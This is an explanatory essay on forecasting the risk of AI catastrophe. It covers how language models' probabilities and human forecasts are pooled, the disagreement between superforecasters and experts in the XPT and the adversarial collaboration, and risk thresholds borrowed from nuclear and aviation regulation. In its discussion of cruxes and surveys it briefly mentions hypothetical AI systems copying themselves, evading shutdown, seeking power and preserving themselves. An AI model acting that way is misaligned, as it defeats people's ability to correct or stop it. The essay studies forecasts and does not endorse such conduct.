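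ForecastBench gives human and AI forecasters a market price for each market question, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether 527 entries had improved on that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

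ForecastBench's own baseline models scored much higher when they were given the market price. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it on the same questions. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9. AIRO's models are newer and can search the web, so they may need a price less. But no market offers a useful price for extinction, so the closest substitute they can find is other people's estimates of the risk.

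For distant events, people often fall back on checking whether forecasters agree. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two AI forecasting systems for the probability that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring if the three reached their answers separately, using methods that have worked before. AI catastrophe is a harder case, because people with good forecasting records disagree about it and AI models can read what those people have written.

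### What a model's probability refers to

Calling AIRO's 6% a credence assumes that an AI model has beliefs, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs". The middle 90% of AI researchers gave figures between 0% and 70%, while the middle 90% of the 241 models in that study gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%. If the models were repeating an average of human opinion, their figures would fall in a narrow range like this, but that alone wouldn't explain why more expensive models gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

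A single model doesn't always give the same number either. The study put the question to each model five times at every setting. Nearly half of the variation among individual answers came from repeating the question, and the rest from differences between models and settings. "The model's probability" could therefore mean one answer or the average of many.

Related answers may also contradict one another. A system might give a candidate a higher probability of winning by at least 5% than of winning by at least 1%, which shows that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to reconcile such forecasts using the reasoning behind them. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. But when they asked a model without special training to reconcile the forecasts, the results were perfectly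 consistent and less accurate than the originals, so consistency alone doesn't show that forecasts are right.

A model's probability can be useful even if it isn't a belief. If the model is well calibrated, a reader can use its next 10% forecast much as they would use a weather forecast. ForecastBench provides evidence about calibration on questions that resolve soon. Relying on the same models to forecast AI catastrophe means assuming that their skill carries over to a question that has no past cases, no useful market price, and no chance to correct them afterwards. The XPT found no link between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views on extinction, so a good short-range record is only a weak reason to trust a forecaster's p(doom). No study has shown that it is a stronger reason to trust an AI model's.

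Developers could test how much the models depend on human estimates by training one on data that leaves out every published p(doom), as the study of 241 models suggests, and then asking it the same question. An answer near 10% would be harder to dismiss as repeating the surveys' estimates, though the model would still have learned from people's arguments about AI.

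## Combining many people's numbers

Surveys and panels collect many people's probabilities but usually publish a single number. Combining the probabilities into that number is called pooling, and the choice of pooling rule can change the result a great deal. The AI Impacts survey's 1,321 answers, for example, have a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

### Five forecasts, three rules

Suppose five people put the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%.

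The arithmetic **mean** is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people, (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 90) / 5, or 23.2%. The **median** is the middle answer, 5%.

To take the **geometric mean of odds**, we convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the odds together, and take the nth root, where n is the number of people. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. Their product is about 0.0000012, and its fifth root is 0.0654. Converting back to a probability gives 0.0654 / 1.0654, or 6.1%. Forecasters also call this method averaging the log odds, because it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back.

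| Rule | All five people | Without the 0.1% | Without the 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.2% | 29.0% | 6.5% |
| Median | 5% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 15.7% | 1.9% |

Leaving out the person at 90% lowers the mean by 16.7 percentage points. No other single omission changes any of the three figures by as much. But switching from the mean to the median lowers the result by 18.2 points, so in this case the choice of rule affects the result more than leaving out any one person.

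The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to very small numbers. If the most optimistic person said one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the mean would still be 23.2% and the median 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 6.1% to 0.4%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. Grilo (2024) reports in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 7 of 163 forecasters in the XPT gave a zero for extinction from AI. To use the geometric mean, an analyst must drop those zeros or replace them. Replacing them with one in a million gives a result about 2.4 times as high as replacing them with one in a quadrillion.

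### Pushing the answer outwards

Some forecasters then **extremize** the pooled figure by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. The usual reason is that each person has only part of the evidence and so stays too close to 50%. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tentatively recommends this because of a theorem by Eric Neyman, which supports a power of about 1.73 for large groups. That power would turn the five people's 6.1% into 0.9%. A power of 2.5, which forecasters have also tried, would turn it into 0.1%, the most optimistic person's answer.

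Pushing away from 50% makes sense if someone with no evidence should start at 50%. Where past questions provide a record, Sevilla more hesitantly suggests starting from the rate at which they resolved "yes". There is no such rate for AI catastrophe, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the starting point is 1%, the 6.1% is already above it, so a power of 1.73 raises the result to 20%.

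Resolved questions provide some evidence about which rule works best. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default, partly because it beat the mean and the median in two large tests. One test used 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and gave recent forecasts more weight. The geometric mean of odds had an average Brier score of 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Extremizing with a power of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily mattered more than the choice of rule, since the geometric mean scored 0.130 without it. These results are weak evidence about how to pool forecasts of extinction, which range over far more orders of magnitude.

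### What each rule assumes

Taking the mean is right when the forecasts come from rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean partly for this reason. Suppose a reader thinks that one of the five forecasters has the right model of AI, but has no idea which. She gives each a 20% chance, so by the law of total probability her credence is the mean of their forecasts, 23.2%. If she trusts some more than others, she can use unequal weights.

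Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that averaging a group's probabilities can represent the group fairly but uses its evidence poorly. One problem is that the result can depend on whether the averaging happens before or after people update on new evidence. Suppose two people put the risk from AI at 50% and 1%, and then both learn something that is ten times as likely if AI is safe. Averaging first and then updating gives 3.3%, while updating first and then averaging gives 4.6%. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 1% in either order.

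The reader with rival hypotheses can answer this. The person at 1% thought reassuring news was more likely than the person at 50% did, so the news should also make her trust the person at 1% more. If she adjusts her weights to reflect this, she gets 3.3% by both routes. The mean is therefore defensible as long as she doesn't keep the weights fixed.

People with independent evidence need a different rule, because their combined evidence can justify a probability outside the range of their answers. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, separately gather evidence, and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, so together they have 9 to 1, and the pooled probability should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, it should be 50%. In general,

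pooled odds = starting odds × (odds₁ / starting odds) × … × (oddsₙ / starting odds).

This formula combines the five forecasts into a probability of about 1 in 835,000 if everyone started at 50%, and 99% if everyone started at 1%. So we can learn almost nothing from the forecasts without knowing what probability each person started from.

Dietrich and List recommend multiplying like this for people with private evidence, and the geometric mean for people who have the same evidence but interpret it differently. AI forecasters seem closer to the second group, since they mostly read the same papers, test results and arguments. Multiplying their odds would count that evidence again for each person. But employees who have seen an unreleased model share some evidence that outsiders lack, and Dietrich and List say that neither rule is justified when only part of a group shares a piece of information.

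The geometric mean of odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when there are more than two outcomes. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Pooling the odds for each outcome separately gives 32.5% three times, which adds up to 97.5%. Dietrich and List's version avoids this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for every outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

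Rescaling makes the answer depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose one person gives extinction 10%, disempowerment without extinction 80%, and a good future 10%. Another gives the same outcomes 10%, 10% and 80%. If we pool only "extinction" and "no extinction", we get 10% for extinction, as both people said. If we pool all three outcomes, we get 15%. The arithmetic mean gives 10% in both cases.

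None of these rules gives a useful result when people have answered different questions. If one person gives a 90% probability that humanity will ever lose most of its potential, and another gives a 0.1% probability of extinction by 2030, the mean is about 45%. That is the probability of winning a bet in which a coin toss decides which of the two events counts.

### Whose probability is the pooled figure?

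The combined figure of 23.2% is the probability someone would assign if they trusted all five forecasters equally and had no other evidence. None of the five assigns that probability.

Dietrich and List describe two ways a group can use a combined number. Members may privately keep their own views and accept the number as a compromise when they speak for the group, or they may all adopt it as their own belief. A published panel median is at most a compromise, and the panellists don't have to accept it.

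Elkin and Pettigrew conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single rule suits every purpose. Briefing a policymaker, scoring a group's record, updating one's own opinion and deciding on a group's behalf can call for different rules. For example, giving everyone equal weight may be fair when a committee has to act together, but a reader who wants an accurate belief should give more weight to better forecasters if she can identify them.

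In principle, the reader could treat the five answers as evidence. She would estimate how likely people would be to give those answers if catastrophe were coming and if it were not, then update her own prior by Bayes' theorem. Dietrich and List call this the natural approach for a strict Bayesian, though they doubt that anyone has the detailed model it requires. A weather forecaster's record can supply such a model, but nobody knows how worried experts tend to be about AI when no catastrophe is coming.

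Two cases from the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds* show why people's answers alone aren't enough to decide how to combine them. In the first, nine people say that a random lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is 1%, and buying tickets on that basis would be foolish. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The numbers are the same in both cases, but in the second the tenth person's estimate is the better one to use.

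It is therefore reasonable to adopt a group's figure if you can't tell whose reasoning is better and the members answered your question, know more than you do, and didn't simply copy one another. Someone new to AI risk may be in roughly that position. The mean is probably the better starting point for her, because forecasters seem to disagree more because they hold different theories than because of random error around a shared estimate, although one very pessimistic person can dominate the mean. Once she has studied the arguments, she has reasons to trust some forecasters more than others, so an equally weighted figure is no longer her best guess.

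### "Dissolving" AI risk

Bates estimated a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but this figure depended heavily on the rule he used to combine people's answers. He wrote his 2022 essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. He asked 42 people, recruited through Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, for the probability of each step in a chain adapted from Carlsmith's. Treating the survey's central answers as certain gave 18.7%.

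Bates thought this ignored how uncertain each step was, so he had a computer generate 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, it multiplied a random respondent's answer to the first step by another random respondent's answer to the second, and so on. He took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none, the expected number would be five billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

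Multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes very low synthetic forecasts common, because high answers can't offset a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the result unchanged. About half of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and roughly one in twenty was 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 was 1.6%.

An employee of the foundation behind the fund, commenting in a personal capacity, objected to that last step. Suppose you toss a fair coin to choose a second coin. If the first lands heads, the second has a 99% probability of heads, and otherwise it has a 1% probability. The probability that the second coin lands heads is

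0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 1% = 50%.

The geometric mean of 99% and 1% for heads is √(0.99 × 0.01), or 9.9%. The same calculation gives 9.9% for tails. One of the two must happen, yet their probabilities add up to about 20%, so the geometric mean can't be the right way to average over possible worlds.

Bates replied that he had used the geometric mean of odds, which the essay hadn't made clear. That method gives the correct 50% here, but only because the two coins are mirror images. If the second coin's probability of heads is either 49% or 1%, the correct answer is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Someone who believed the 9% would turn down a bet that wins $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails, even though it gains $5 on average.

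The objection is sound, because if the 5,000 synthetic forecasts are equally likely descriptions of our world, the probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, about 9.6%. Bates answered that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the whole distribution than about any average.

A separate objection is that the method mixes different people's answers. One reader imagined Aida, who gives each of six steps 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's overall probability is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so a person who trusts them equally should estimate 47%. If we instead choose between them at random at every step, the average overall probability is only 2.6%, because Bjorn supplies all six answers in only one of the 64 equally likely combinations. Choosing separately at each step would be right if Aida and Bjorn disagreed about six unrelated facts, but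 it is wrong if one general difference, such as how capable they expect AI to be, explains all six disagreements.

Bates tested how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own answers together:

| Average | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Two decisions by the analyst can thus change the figure drawn from one small survey by a factor of eleven. The arithmetic mean of the unmixed answers, 17.3%, is close to the 18.7% that Bates set out to correct.

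Bates's point about distributions still holds. At most 1.5 of the 9.6 percentage points can come from the half of the synthetic forecasts below 3%, so the average depends mostly on a minority of dangerous scenarios. If our uncertainty looks roughly like that, finding out which kind of world we live in could be worth more than refining the average. Bates found that one of the most informative steps was whether AI systems that seek power would disempower humanity. Respondents who called themselves experts thought people would fail to stop such systems about three times in four, while the others gave roughly even odds. But his claim that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3% needs the same caution as the 1.6%, because his "worlds" are combinations of survey answers and he drew each answer independently.

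### What a median conceals

Forecasts within a single group can differ by many orders of magnitude. titotal found in the XPT's individual answers that AI experts' probabilities for extinction from AI by 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered for 2100, the highest probability was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The AI experts' answers for 2100 were closer together, with most of the 29 between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Forecasts of extinction from nuclear war generally varied less.

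The superforecasters' median for 2100 is 0.38% and the AI experts' is 3%, an eightfold difference. Forecasts within each group differ by far more, so quoting the two medians side by side wrongly suggests that each group holds a single view.

If 50 forecasters say one in a million, one says 0.38%, and 50 say 20%, their median is 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters', although only one of them believes anything close to it. The mean is 9.9%, which none of them believes. Similarly, AIRO's median of four models gives little sign that one model's number was far below the rest.

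Counting orders of magnitude can also exaggerate a disagreement. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in a trillion would both reject a precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is above 10%. A minister deciding on that precaution would find it more useful to know how many people put the risk above 10%. In the imaginary group nearly half do, but the minister could not learn that from the median or the mean. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* advises publishing the number of forecasters and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their answers. For this group the percentiles would be one in a million, 0.38% and 20%, so the minister could at least see that the forecasters had not converged on 0.38%.

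## Why forecasting communities give different numbers

Superforecasters usually give low probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and people who work on AI safety usually give high ones. Loose definitions of doom account for many of the differences between published figures, but not for the difference in the XPT, where everyone answered the same written questions.

### The XPT's medians

The XPT used the 10% definition of a global catastrophe. Its extinction question also covered any fall in the human population to below 5,000. Hadshar, a researcher who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

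| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Global catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Global catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Dividing the last row by the third estimates how likely each group thought a global catastrophe was to end in extinction, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These figures are approximate because they are ratios of medians, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity.

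Participants had plenty of time to persuade one another. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and participants debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. After a fourth stage, forecasts closed on 31 October 2022. Most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament, though they had 59 questions to discuss. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments and used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions.

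Neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that when people no longer risk being proved wrong, they look for evidence that confirms what they already think. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those participants expected dangerous AI to arrive only after the short-range questions had closed.

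Their second piece of evidence is harder to dismiss. The most worried participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, and in both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Hadshar reports that among the top fifth of these predictors, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, less than a threefold difference. But that top fifth included only five experts. Superforecasters also scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known and argued with for years. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with a community rather than insight into AI.

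### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

Some readers of the XPT results thought the superforecasters hadn't properly understood the case for worrying about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with the 22-person study that Lohn discussed. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had argued their case well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to give more than 10%.

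The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read about the case for AI risk beforehand and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. All participants argued on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual, requiring either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. One reader who expects AI to take over thought this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they had in mind, since an AI takeover needn't shrink the economy or kill most people. The results therefore can't be compared directly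 with Christiano's 22% for takeover.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The disagreement doesn't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding. At the end of their study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's position largely matched what the other group wrote. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

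Two forecasters who are equally unsure about each step in a scenario can give very different probabilities of extinction if they disagree about what happens when a step fails. Someone who thinks extinction requires six separate things to go wrong, each with an independent 50% chance, should put it at 1.6%. Someone who thinks survival requires six separate things to go right, with the same odds, should put extinction at 98.4%.

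### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. They wanted questions that would be answered by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of the best four.

A useful crux must have a good chance of changing someone's mind, so the researchers considered both how far each answer would move a person's estimate and how likely that answer was. In one example, a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% gives some event a 20% chance. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. A sceptic who starts at 1% might also give an event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happens and 0.41% if it doesn't. At least half of each group had a question about as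 informative as these, which is 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

The two groups mostly found different questions informative. The concerned group's most informative questions were about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Neither group thought AI's near-term effects on the economy would tell them much. Both would learn a lot from whether people they respected had changed their minds by 2030, perhaps because they would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence.

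The question about AI copying itself and evading shutdown is one of the best for bringing the sides together, but learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

This sounds like a discouraging result, but simple arithmetic makes large expected reductions unlikely. Suppose the concerned person and the sceptic in the example above had the same event in mind. If it happens, the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to 2.8. If it doesn't, the gap grows to 29.3. The average is

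0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points,

which is exactly where they started. As long as the concerned person's estimate stays the higher one, a question can narrow the gap on average only if the two disagree about how likely each answer is. So the 5% doesn't mean that evidence can't bring these people together. A surprising answer could still close most of the gap, but neither side expects one.

Better questions might still help. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for finding them. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 skilled generalist forecasters, asking each for a plausible event that would substantially change their probability of extinction from AI. They could then ask what would matter next if that event happened, which produced a tree of possibilities. The interviews led to 75 precisely worded questions.

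Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. However, the sample was tiny, and even the best popular question was only 0.28% as informative as learning whether extinction would happen. The best interview question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective, reached 6.3%.

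### A wider outcome and a longer horizon

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave much higher numbers when the question was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, rather than about extinction. Their median was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. The gap was still large, so the two sides disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

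Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The sceptics' figure was 250 times their probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group's was twice their own.

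The question changed both the outcome and the deadline, so the answers can't show how much each contributed. But the deadline probably mattered a great deal. Participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics chose such a late date even though they thought AI would very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. On this view, the dangerous period is mostly after 2100, so a question with a 2100 deadline includes most of the risk that the concerned group expects and leaves out most of the risk that the sceptics expect.

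A survey after the XPT gives this only uncertain support. The superforecasters who answered it had given a median probability of 0.225% in the tournament for human extinction from AI by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to substitute fully for human labour, exists by 2070, their median was 1%. But the survey question about human extinction did not specify that AI had to cause it. Superforecasters in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so the assumption may not have raised their estimate at all.

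### Tools, agents and unfamiliar arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers to look for other sources of disagreement. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The second group also knew more about AI safety. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

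Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Sixty-three per cent of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Participants who were more familiar with the idea tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squaring that gives about 5%, the share of the variation in answers that familiarity could account for statistically.

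Even this weak link may exist because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, not because reading about it makes them worried. Only about a tenth of those invited responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. The survey measured agreement with statements, so it can't show how much a change in familiarity would change anyone's p(doom). When Field had participants read a short passage about AI, their views barely changed, whichever passage they read.

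The adversarial collaboration is a more direct test of whether unfamiliarity explains low forecasts. Its sceptics spent weeks studying the arguments and could summarise them well, yet their median stayed near 0.1%. Unfamiliarity may explain why an engineer who has never thought about the subject dismisses it, but not why these sceptics gave such low numbers.

### Where the groups agree

For LEAP's smaller disaster, which has a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, superforecasters gave a higher probability (70%) than experts (62%), reversing the usual order. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

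Superforecasters can give high probabilities to AI harms. The disagreement between forecasting communities appears somewhere between a disaster that kills 50 people and one that kills hundreds of millions. A cyberattack on a power grid resembles things that have already happened, so a forecaster can start from past events and adjust for better AI. No such record exists for AI killing a tenth of humanity, so forecasters have to rely much more on arguments about what very capable systems would do.

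This comparison combines LEAP figures from 2026 with XPT figures from 2022, and the two studies had different participants. The institute's account of the ninth wave doesn't give the superforecasters' median for a global catastrophe. Their views on that event may have moved closer to the experts' since 2022.

### Which explanations fit

The explanation that best fits these results is that the groups had different starting points. The sceptics started from a world that changes slowly, while the concerned group started from one species displacing another. Choosing between these is a version of the reference class problem. The concerned group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

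Rosenberg and colleagues see this as a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. One reader of the institute's summary suggested a simpler cause. Anyone who expects the future to break with the past needs a long argument to explain why, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another reader agreed but saw this as a problem for the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That is a good reason for a low prior, but it isn't enough to justify 0.12% over 5%, because nobody has counted how often such arguments succeed.

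Access to different evidence probably explains less of the gap. The two sides in the 2023 project discussed the same material for eight weeks and hardly converged, but they disagreed about what it showed. The sceptics generally discounted theoretical arguments until a real system behaved as predicted, while the concerned group treated the arguments as evidence.

Selection explains part of the gap between the groups' averages. The organisers of the 2023 project chose people because they disagreed, so 20% and 0.12% don't show what AI experts and superforecasters in general believe. The XPT's organisers didn't choose participants for their views on AI, but 42% of its experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are also more likely to become AI safety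 experts. Superforecasters earned their status on questions that typically stay open for months, and expecting little change often works well on such questions.

The median AI expert in the XPT gave a 12% probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, LEAP's larger panel gave 5% for nearly the same event, although AI had meanwhile advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The most likely reason seems to be that the two studies recruited different experts. Accuracy doesn't show whether to trust experts or forecasters more, since both groups did about equally well on the XPT's resolved questions.

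The numbers may also differ because superforecasters are more willing to write very small ones. The college graduates' answers fell from percentages to one in millions when the format changed, so habits like this can have huge effects. The sceptics' initial forecasts in 2023 ranged from 3% down to one in a billion, and the differences at the bottom of that range may mean little. But the same group gave 30% for bad outcomes over a thousand years, so they weren't avoiding large numbers, and they clearly thought that an existential catastrophe by 2100 was far less likely.

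The groups may also mean different things by "probability", but this seems unlikely. A safety researcher who starts from an argument seems to be reporting a degree of belief. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% is a degree of belief too, even if the frequencies of past events influenced it. Experts and superforecasters also give similar numbers for smaller AI harms, which would be a strange coincidence if they were using different concepts. However, none of these projects seems to have asked participants what they meant.

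Forecasters may still differ over which numbers count as alarming. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Hadshar and the institute found that both superforecasters and experts in the XPT would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks, and the largest share of 100 new researchers' time. The superforecasters chose this even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100.

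## What company and regulatory risk thresholds refer to

A **risk threshold** is a limit, set in advance, on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might forbid any activity with more than a one in a million chance per year of killing 1,000 people. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are based on what a model can do. These don't account for how many people want to misuse the model, whether the safeguards would stop them, or what else they would need to cause harm.

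### Limits for reactors and aeroplanes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of severe damage to the reactor's core, and a one in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radioactivity. If each of the country's roughly 94 reactors only just met the first benchmark, the United States should expect about one severely damaged core a century.

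Aviation regulators want any single failure condition that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's own systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

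These limits are frequencies per unit of exposure, such as a reactor-year or a flight hour. "One in 10,000" is meaningless without the unit. An AI model that causes a disaster in one of every 10,000 years of use is very different from one that does so in one of every 10,000 conversations.

Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that one faulty sensor could trigger software that pushed the nose down, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

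### A credence about a rate

A reactor's failure rate is supposed to be a fact about the reactor, but engineers are unsure of its value. In 1981, the American risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed that engineers state both the rate and their uncertainty about it. The rate is a frequency, the share of reactor-years that would end in an accident if the reactor ran for a very long time. The uncertainty is a set of credences about that rate. Kaplan and Garrick called the combination **probability of frequency**.

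Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a reactor's core would suffer severe damage once in 100,000 years, and 10% confident that the rate is once in 1,000 years. Her average is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109,

or about one in 9,200 a year. She is 90% confident that the reactor meets the benchmark of one in 10,000, yet her average rate exceeds it. A regulator therefore has to say whether the limit applies to the average or to a rate that the engineer is, say, 95% sure of not exceeding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally compares averages with its benchmarks.

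This works for AI harms that could happen many times, such as a model giving a user instructions for a weapon, but it is harder to apply to extinction. Kaplan and Garrick allowed the repeated trials to be imaginary, but nobody can observe how many imagined worlds end in extinction.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that gives this result at least a 5% chance is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is about 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

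| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

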